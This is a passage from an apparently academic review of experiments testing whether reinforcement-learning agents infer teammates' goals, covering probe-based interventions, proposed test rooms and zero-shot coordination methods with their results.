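They did this in specially built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. The team wrote "never" onto squares of the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one, and counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. In one set of levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other they were for a box. Each set contained 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For comparison, the team repeated the interventions with weights from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size. The table shows how often each kind of intervention succeeded.

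| Layer altered | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box's path, trained probes | Box's path, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A control is necessary because even random probes redirected the agent's own path in about 30% of attempts. This was presumably because each level had only two sensible routes, so any change that disrupted the short one could send the agent down the long one. The random probes' results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across the five used at each layer, so a researcher who tried only one might have concluded that random changes did nothing, or that they worked nearly as well as meaningful ones. The box results for the third layer are the clearest, because random changes there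 hardly ever produced the intended route.

Bush and colleagues also checked that the agent's plan had changed along with its moves. After an intervention, the probes often showed a connected path along the new route, including squares the team had not altered. In a separate experiment, they made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, and the plans they read from it improved during the wait. This improvement would be hard to explain if the probes were picking up a by-product of each move.

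### Interventions on representations of partners

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest equivalent for partners in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. They trained pairs of recurrent-network agents alongside a parallel experiment on mice. Each agent had its own port in a grid world, and in the cooperative phase both earned a reward only if they poked their ports within a short time of each other. The agents learned to wait near their ports when their partner was still far away.

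The team identified "hold" units, which were most active when the agent was close to its port and its partner was far from the other port, and "proceed" units, which were most active when both were close. They then removed units from ten trained pairs. Without the proceed units, the agents made 73% fewer pokes. Without the hold units, they poked about as often as before, but more of their pokes went unmatched. Removing random units had little effect, whether the team matched the number of units removed or their variance.

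The two removals caused different failures, which is better evidence than a general drop in performance would be. But the agent can see its partner's position, and the hold units can be described completely by how far each agent is from its port. A rule of waiting when the partner is farther from its port than the agent is from its own explains the behaviour as well as any estimate of what the partner intends.

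Removing a unit is also less informative than overwriting its activity, because removal can show that an agent needs the unit but not what the unit represents. A stronger test would be to activate the hold units when both agents were at their ports, and see whether the agent waited for a partner that had already arrived. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* describes an earlier study from the same laboratory with the same limit. Disrupting the activity patterns that two interacting agents shared greatly reduced their social behaviour, but didn't show what the patterns represented.

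Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, studied agents that search a maze together. Some units in their networks responded to the partner's location, and others to the distance between the two agents. Removing 20 of the distance units worsened the network's predictions of that distance more than removing 20 random units did. Fang and colleagues had explicitly trained the network to predict its partner, so we can infer little from this result about what task reward can produce. The effect they found was also on a prediction rather than on a choice of action.

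Their agents could exchange short messages. In another experiment, the team replaced a true message with a symbol previously associated with a distractor, and the receiving agent changed course towards the false target. This is the pattern to look for, since the content of the change determined where the agent went. But the team altered what the agent received, and any agent that responds to messages could be misled in this way. An equivalent test for goal inference would alter the agent's estimate of the other agent's goal and leave its observations unchanged.

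Lorè and colleagues took two useful precautions, although they studied language models playing repeated games. They looked for a direction in the models' activations that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from self-serving ones. They used equal numbers of cases in which the partner had just made each of its two possible moves, so the direction could not simply encode the partner's last move. Then they removed the activations' component along that direction whenever the model chose an action, and let the rest of the game play out. Letting the game continue mattered because a changed move also changes the partner's reply and everything the model responds to afterwards. With the component removed, the models switched between actions more often.

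### Errors that match the variable

A person who wrongly believes that the right-hand station is free will walk there and find it occupied. An agent with a belief-like variable should make the same kind of mistake. In the workshop with the pillar, a partner who wants the right-hand station steps left 27% of the time. If such an agent sees this single step, it should estimate that its partner is going left, go right, and collide with the partner.

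An experimenter can compare the reading with the agent's choice in every trial. If the reading guides the agent, the two should agree almost always, even when the reading is wrong. If the reading and the choice were independent and each was correct in 73% of trials, they would agree in only 61% of trials (0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27).

Arghal and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a model's own goal. They decoded where the model represented itself and the goal square, then judged its moves against both this decoded map and the real one. The moves were broadly consistent with the decoded map. A step that looks like a mistake in the real grid may be sensible if the model represents the goal in the wrong place.

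*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) introduces a "belief-action gap rate", which measures how often a language-model agent correctly estimates which skill its teammate is carrying out but fails to turn that estimate into a suitable action. The same measure for incorrect estimates would be more revealing, because an agent that uses its estimate and one that responds directly to the teammate may act alike when the estimate is right but should act differently when it is wrong.

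The type of error can also be informative. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that language models have separate attention heads, components that gather information from earlier text, for two kinds of belief. Failures in one set resemble letting another person's belief distort a judgement of fact, while failures in the other resemble letting the model's own knowledge override that person's belief. Adjusting the heads could steer a model towards the belief needed to answer a question. This evidence comes from written questions, not movements, but the mistakes differ enough to suggest what each set of heads does.

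Matching errors can still mislead, because one misleading step may cause both the wrong reading and the wrong move. An agent that follows the rule "go the opposite way from the partner's step" would collide in the same 27% of trials. The experimenter therefore needs mistakes that the simple rule would avoid. With the partner who goes left on nine days out of ten, the probability of the right-hand goal is still only 0.45 after two steps to the right, so an agent that infers goals should go right. If the partner is going right that day, the agent collides. Its collision is better evidence of inference than a higher score, because an agent that only counted steps would have gone left and earned the full 2 points.

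A sceptic could still reply that the agent may have learned a separate threshold for each partner, three steps for this one and one step for the others. Thresholds would be a much weaker explanation if the agent still responded correctly after a change to the room altered what a step indicates about a partner's goal.

### A wall that makes steps uninformative

Suppose the partner starts in a passage below the corridor, and the only way out is a gap three squares to the right. In the plan below, L and R are the two stations, P is the partner, # is wall and a dot is open floor.

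```
L . . . . . . . . . R
# # # # # # # # . # #
# # . . . P . . . # #
```

Whichever station the partner wants, it has to begin by walking right. The inverse planning method that Doering and colleagues used for comparison with their network shows what these steps are worth:

P(next square v | goal g) ∝ exp(−β × distance from v to g)

Distance is the length of the shortest walkable route. A step to the right brings the partner one square closer to both R and L, because the route to L leads through the gap. With β at 0.5, the probability of stepping right is therefore 0.73 for both goals. The likelihood ratio is 1, so three steps to the right leave the posterior at 0.5. An agent that counts steps will still reach 0.95, as it would in the open corridor.

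If the partner goes through the gap and takes one step left along the upper corridor, the posterior for the right-hand station falls to 0.27. The net count is still two steps to the right, which corresponds to 0.88, so the two methods now favour opposite stations.

The experimenter can see the difference without a probe by placing the agent in the upper corridor, halfway between the stations, and making it choose after the partner's third step. The safe middle job, worth 1.6 points, is available again. With the posterior at 0.5, going to the left-hand station is worth 1 point on average, so an agent that infers goals should take the middle job. An agent that counts steps will go left and earn 0.6 points less on average.

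An agent might also take the middle job because an unfamiliar wall made it cautious. A second room, with another gap three squares to the left of the start, rules this out. A partner who wanted L would now leave by the left-hand gap, so three steps to the right are again evidence of the partner's goal.

| Room | Posterior for the right-hand station after three steps right | Agent that infers goals | Agent that counts steps | Agent that becomes cautious near new walls |
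|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gap, on the right | 0.50 | Middle job | Left-hand station | Middle job |
| A gap on each side | 0.95 | Left-hand station | Left-hand station | Middle job |

The partner takes the same path to the same final position in both rooms, so only an agent that takes into account the routes available to the partner should behave differently between the two rooms.

The agent must have encountered walls during training, but not in these arrangements. Otherwise, it could learn from reward to ignore the first three steps whenever it saw the first room. It must also be able to do the necessary planning. Arghal and colleagues warn that repeated failure in a behavioural test may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. The experimenter should therefore place the agent at P and check that it can find its own way to L through the right-hand gap. If it can't, its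 failure to allow for the partner's detour doesn't show that it never infers goals in simpler rooms.

With the wall, the experimenter can also separate the count from the posterior inside the network, which was impossible in the open corridor. In the room with one gap, three steps to the right should produce a count of 3 but log-odds of 0. If the experimenter then raises the log-odds to 2, a probability of 0.88, the agent should give up the middle job and go left. Raising them only to 1, or 0.73, should leave it in the middle, because the threshold is 0.8. A change that only disrupted the network would be unlikely to make the agent switch at that threshold.

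### Overwriting a partner's landmark

The same approach would show whether agents like the Tartu team's use what the probes found in their first hidden layer. Call the agents A, B and C, and number the landmarks 1 to 3. In the chosen situation, A is heading for landmark 1, B for 2 and C for 3. The experimenter changes A's activations so that they indicate that B is heading for landmark 1:

new activations = old activations + α (w₁ − w₂)

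Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights for landmarks 1 and 2 in a probe for B's destination, and the experimenter chooses α to set the strength of the edit. The edit raises the probe's log-odds for landmark 1 over landmark 2 by α times the squared length of w₁ − w₂. Because these agents have no memory, the experimenter must repeat the edit at every time step.

If A uses an estimate of B's goal, it should leave landmark 1 to B and turn towards landmark 2. But successful agents cover different landmarks, so the probe may have detected A's own plan instead. Overwriting that plan would also send A to landmark 2.

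To tell whether the edit changes B's supposed destination or A's own plan, the experimenter can repeat it when A is heading for landmark 3, B for 2 and C for 1. A's landmark is still free, so a change in B's supposed destination gives A no reason to change course. If the edit alters A's own plan, it should push A towards landmark 2 here too.

| What the edited activations do | A was heading for landmark 1 | A was heading for landmark 3 |
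|---|---|---|
| Represent B's goal, and A uses it | A turns to landmark 2 | A stays on course |
| Represent A's own plan | A turns to landmark 2 | A turns towards landmark 2 |
| Carry information that A doesn't use | No more change than after a random edit | No more change than after a random edit |

The experimenter should first replay recorded movements for B and C. Otherwise B might see A approaching landmark 2 and go to landmark 1 instead, which would make the false estimate true and prevent the collision it should have caused. Once A's own response is clear, B and C can react freely.

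Those who think that task reward produces models of partners should expect the pattern in the top row. Sceptics should expect the bottom row, with A continuing towards whichever landmark the layout assigns to it. Supporters of built-in inference would not be surprised by the bottom row either, but they would expect the top row from an agent designed around a goal estimate, provided that its policy depends on that estimate. Doering and colleagues' edits to beliefs show that labelling a variable a belief doesn't guarantee this. Those who think that only successful adaptation matters make no prediction about the edit, because they judge A by how well the agents cover the landmarks when nobody is interfering.

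Even the top row would not show that A had inferred B's goal from movement, because A sees only a snapshot. To test for this inference, the experimenter would have to give A a memory, bring B to the same spot by different paths, and check whether the paths alone change both the estimate and A's choice.

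## Whether agents can read partners they never trained with

If an agent has learned always to go left because its training partners always went right, it will collide with a new partner heading for the left-hstation, even when it can see that partner walking straight there. An agent that infers goals from movement should avoid the collision, because a step to the left is evidence of a new partner's goal too. Researchers therefore test trained agents with partners they have never met. The problem is called zero-shot coordination when the agent gets no further practice with the new partner.

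Agents that learn together are especially likely to fail with new partners. Each agent learns partly from the others' habits, so a team can develop behavior that works only among its own members. This is called co-adaptation, and it can look like mutual understanding until the team's membership changes.

### Partners who always go to the same place

The second experiment in *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* put one trained agent with two programmed partners, each of which went straight to its own fixed landmark. The Tartu researchers called these partners "Sheldons", after the television character who insists on his spot on the couch. The trained agent had to cover the third landmark. Each training run produced three agents, and any of the three landmarks could be the free one, which made nine combinations per run. The team tested every combination for 4,000 episodes,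 over five runs, and counted an episode as a success if the agents covered all three landmarks.

They compared standard training with three variants. Shuffling changes the order of the agents in every episode. Sharing uses one network for all three agents, so none can develop its own preference. The ensemble method trains several policies for each position in the team, so every agent meets a wider range of teammates. The table gives success rates, with standard deviations in brackets.

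| Training | With familiar partners | With fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.552 (0.098) | 0.310 (0.299) |
| Ensemble | 0.608 (0.048) | 0.295 (0.324) |
| Shuffled order | 0.430 (0.076) | 0.404 (0.055) |
| Shared network | 0.328 (0.077) | 0.380 (0.053) |

The two methods that did best with familiar partners did worst with fixed ones. Their large spreads suggest why. An agent that always went to its favourite landmark could succeed only when that landmark was free, which happens in a third of the pairings. Its average could not exceed 0.33, and its results would be either good or close to zero. One standard run, which the team reports in full, looks much like this:

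| Landmark left free | Success of agent 1 | Success of agent 2 | Success of agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Landmark 2 | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Landmark 3 | 3% | 2% | 78% |

Every agent did best when its favourite landmark was free. Agents 1 and 2 sometimes managed their second choice, but agent 3 nearly always failed at any landmark other than its favourite. The nine figures average 33%, with a standard deviation of 31 points, close to the result for all five runs. With its own teammates, this trio succeeded in 48% of episodes, so a stranger who left an agent's favourite landmark free was a better partner than a teammate.

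The ensembles gave agents more partners to learn from, but the agents still came to favour particular landmarks. If an agent's teammates all leave the same landmark free, the agent doesn't learn what to do when they leave a different one free. The shared network did better with fixed partners because they always do their part, whereas copies of one network tend to head for the same landmark and get in each other's way. Its improvement therefore doesn't show that it can read its partners.

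Shuffling comes closest to the result that goal inference predicts, since success hardly fell and varied little between pairings. But the success rate was only 0.404, and an agent that picked a landmark at random and always reached it would succeed a third of the time. The fixed partners are reliable, so the trained agent is responsible for every failure except in a few episodes where the landmarks lay too close together. Some of these failures may be due to poor steering, since agents in the run above covered even their favourite landmark in only about 73% of episodes. If the shuffled agents steer about as well, they chose the free landmark in roughly 55% of episodes, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

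Their reported collisions also rose about tenfold, from 0.49 to 4.93. The fixed partners may have caused some of these, but the increase is what one would expect if the agents often headed for occupied landmarks. The statistical evidence that shuffling is better than standard training is also weak. The team's test gives a p-value of 0.044, but it treats the 45 pairings as independent even though they come from only five training runs.

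The agents in the team's probe experiment had also trained with shuffling, but the team did not repeat the probes with fixed partners. The agents may therefore have misjudged where the strangers were going, or judged it correctly but failed to act on it.

### When more variety doesn't help

The Tartu team concluded that agents need to train with a variety of partners, but saw no general way to produce that variety automatically. Since then, researchers have usually generated a population of artificial partners and trained one agent to earn the highest average reward across all of them. Fictitious co-play, for example, trains many pairs separately and keeps early, middle and final versions of each, so that the agent trains with both weak and skilled partners.

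Training with more varied partners does not always make an agent better at working with new ones. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues compared five populations of Overcooked partners in a paper for the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They built one population by searching for cooks who differed as much as possible in how often they picked up onions, picked up dishes and filled pots. This population had the most varied division of labour, but the agent trained with it did worst with new partners, scoring 0.24 compared with 0.38 to 0.51 for the others. The best population had an advantage because its members had learned from randomly weighted rewards for different subtasks, and the test partners were made by a similar method.

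Hedayatian and colleagues then looked for a better predictor of success with new partners. They replaced an agent's partner halfway through an episode and measured how far the score fell, since it should fall if the agent had adjusted to its first partner. The size of the fall had a rank correlation of 0.7 with success with new partners, compared with −0.4 for variety in subtasks. With only five populations, chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. The measure would also give nearly the same result for an agent that noticed the change and adapted immediately as for one that ignored its partners, because the score would barely fall in either case.

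Training with a varied population can even discourage an agent from inferring its partners' goals. Suppose the workshop again offers the safe middle job. An agent that always takes it earns 1.6 points with every partner. An agent that watches three steps, infers the goal as well as the evidence allows, and takes the middle job only when unsure earns 1.73 on average. To earn the extra 0.13 points, an agent has to learn to remember what it saw, estimate the goal and choose a job based on that estimate, all at the same time. Training can easily stop at always taking the middle job.

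### Methods that identify the newcomer

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* addresses this problem by training several specialists instead of one generalist. Its method, TBS, starts with ten pairs of Overcooked agents and measures how well members of different pairs work together:

similarity of A and B = (J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)) / (J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂))

J is the average reward of two agents playing together, and the subscripts mark the two positions in a pair. The similarity is close to 1 if swapping partners doesn't reduce the average reward. TBS groups similar pairs into clusters and trains one specialist to work with each cluster.

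During play, TBS has to decide which specialist to use. Each cluster has a recurrent network that predicts the partner's next high-level action, such as picking up an onion, and a general network trained on all the clusters also predicts this action. TBS selects the cluster whose predictions have stayed closest to the general network's over the episode, and can change its choice at every step. Suppose the general network gives a probability of 0.8 that the partner will fetch an onion, while two cluster networks give 0.7 and 0.3. TBS measures distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.03 for the first cluster and 0.58 for the second, so a few predictions like these would be enough for it to select the first.

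The team tested TBS in seven kitchens with ten new partners. It matched or beat a single generalist in six kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the hardest kitchen, the team increased the training population from 5 to 75 partners. Both methods improved, but TBS improved more, which supports the idea that the generalist had converged on a policy that ignored differences between partners.

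It is less clear that inferring intentions produced the gain. When the team replaced the 44 high-level actions with the six basic ones, such as moving left, performance was only slightly lower. Recognising how a partner tends to move was therefore almost as useful as predicting what it was about to do with an onion.

TALENTS, a related method described in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), finds its own categories of partner. It trains a network to compress recordings of play into a few numbers from which the network can predict an agent's next actions. TALENTS clusters these summaries and trains a cooperator that receives the partner's cluster as an input. With a new partner, it compares each cluster's predictions with what the partner does and gives more weight to the clusters that predict best. The updating rule allows for a partner who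 changes strategy partway, much as Baker and colleagues' model allowed for changing goals. TALENTS outperformed earlier methods with both new artificial partners and people, although it was trained without human data.

Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026), in *MetaMind*, use the agent's own behaviour as the guide, as Self Other-Modeling did. An agent first learns to recover its own goals and beliefs from its own past actions. It checks each answer by feeding it back into its policy to see whether the same actions come out, then applies the procedure to its teammates' actions. Wang and colleagues prove that this identifies the right goal from a known list if

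mismatch < ½ × gap

The mismatch is how far the partner's behaviour departs from what the agent would do with the same goal. The gap is how much worse the nearest wrong goal fits the behaviour than the right one. Reading others by analogy should work with strangers, even those with unfamiliar habits, provided that their habits differ from the agent's by less than the goals differ from one another.

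Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind on StarCraft battles. With their original teams, MetaMind and its strongest rival, MARIE, were fairly close, and MARIE was slightly ahead on four of 13 maps. The researchers then replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a separate training run on the same map. Across eight maps, MetaMind won an average of 62.7% of these battles and MARIE won 25.9%.

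This difference is large, but it is weak evidence about whether agents can read goals, because nine of the 12 maps whose goals the paper lists have only one category of goal, leaving an agent none to identify. The newcomers differed in how they fought. MetaMind also fine-tuned its inference on short stretches of the newcomer's behaviour, so the test allowed some practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when partners have goals outside the known list.

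In the same workshop volume as Hedayatian's paper, Leroy-Stone proposes dividing an agent's internal state into one part for the environment and another for its teammate. The agent would train in imagined episodes with different kinds of teammate. The design has not been tested yet.

### New rooms and human partners

The training methods above vary the partner but usually keep the environment the same. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. One of their tasks is unusually close to reading a goal from movement. Two agents move in a grid with two goal squares and earn a reward only if both reach the same goal square and stay there. The researchers held back some goal positions and partners for testing.

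Agents trained on only one arrangement of goals failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with many partners. Agents trained with copies of themselves across many arrangements handled new goal positions well but did worse with new partners. Zhang and colleagues' method, CECP, first trains a population across many arrangements and then trains a cooperator with that population. When both the goals and the partner were new, the cooperator scored about twice as high as the agents trained with copies of themselves.

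CECP also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. Without this extra objective its performance with new partners clearly fell, so the result doesn't show what task reward can achieve alone. Nor does it require goal inference. "Go to the goal nearer your partner" would work in any arrangement with any partner who walks directly to a goal. (Two agents that both followed this rule might swap places forever, which gives training a reason to find something slightly better.)

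In a separate trial, 73 people played Overcooked with CECP and five other agents. CECP had never seen the kitchens, while the rival methods that trained on single kitchens had practised in them. CECP still earned the most reward, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. People are the best available source of unfamiliar partners because they don't come from the algorithm that generated the training partners, but they may also be harder to work with. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a trial with 40 people in which agents generally scored lower with people than with other artificial agents, which the paper attributes to differences in the players' experience.

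An agent can score well with a person while largely ignoring them. In a study from *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the agent could do most of the cooking by itself. Pairs of people improved gradually as they worked out a shared strategy, but the agent's high baseline hid any similar learning in human-agent pairs. The researchers therefore counted each player's deliveries. The State Blocking trial counted collisions per delivery, which bears more directly on whether the agent anticipates where a person is going. In the trial for *CooT* (2025), a sequence model that adapts to its partner during play, participants ranked seven agents identified only by hat colour. Rankings can reflect qualities that a score misses, though a player might well prefer a fast agent to an attentive one.

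*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) replaces trained policy networks with programs that language models write for Overcooked and two card games. Some of these programs adapt to a partner during play, and in Yokai, one of the card games, they learn from how the partner moves the cards. Checking whether such a program estimates a partner's intentions is far easier than checking a network's activations, because the program can be read directly. But since this approach tests what a language model can write, it doesn't show what an agent would learn from reward.

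### Wider training or wider rules

An agent that succeeds with new partners has learned something that works beyond its training partners, but it may have learned only a larger set of habits rather than how to infer goals. Suppose it trains with 50 partners, learns to recognise ten types from their first few steps, and learns a good response to each type. It will do well with a 51st partner who resembles one of the ten types, and it will look as if it has inferred that partner's goal.

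Most of the new partners in these experiments resembled the ones seen in training. The partners used to test TBS came from the same learning algorithm as its training population, with different random rewards. MetaMind's new partners had trained on the same map, and the unseen partner speeds in Mon-Williams and colleagues' study were within a step of familiar ones. The simple opponents that Weis and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma are defined by five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Training drew opponents from the full range of these probabilities, so a new opponent of the same kind is never far from a familiar one. An opponent that reacted to the last two rounds would be a harder test.

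Weis and colleagues also found that adapting to others can leave an agent open to exploitation. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt to simple opponents and trained another to play against it. The second agent learned to exploit the first one's adaptability and took the larger share of the reward, so an agent that reads a stranger's behaviour correctly can still lose out if the stranger behaves that way on purpose.

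A test that separates goal inference from a wide set of rules should use new partners whose goals are understandable but who break the links between cues and goals that held in training. In the workshop, for example, brisk walkers might have taken the right-hand station nine times out of ten during training. A new partner then walks briskly to the left. With β at 0.5, the probability that this partner wants the right-hand station starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.77, 0.55 and 0.31 over the first three steps. An agent that infers goals should therefore change its prediction on the third step. An agent that sorts partners by pace will never change its prediction, and one that follows the last move will change it on the first step.

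Another new partner could head for a station that no training partner used. Methods that assign newcomers to known types would have to predict a different destination. For a fair test, the agent should already have used that station while working alone, so that it has learned the station is worth reaching. It would then have to apply its own experience to the partner, which is the kind of test that Povinelli and Vonk recommended for chimpanzees.

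A third partner could push a trolley that is too wide for the direct aisle, so that it has to start left to reach the station on the right. The agent should have pushed the trolley itself but never seen a partner do so. The experimenter can check that the trolley alone doesn't confuse the agent by also having it meet the trolley-pusher in an open room, where steps have their usual meaning.

| New partner | Agent that infers goals | Agent with a wide set of rules |
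|---|---|---|
| Brisk walker going left | Changes its estimate on the third step | Changes it on the first step, or never |
| Partner going to a new station | Leaves that station free | Responds as if the partner were going to a familiar one |
| Trolley-pusher who must detour left | Expects the partner on the right | Expects the partner on the left |
| Trolley-pusher in an open room | Reads the steps as usual | Reads the steps as usual |

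People could play these parts too. An experimenter could privately tell each participant which station to head for and give some of them the trolley. The Overcooked trials do not record the partner's true goal, but here the experimenter would know it at every step and could compare it with the agent's choice and the team's score.
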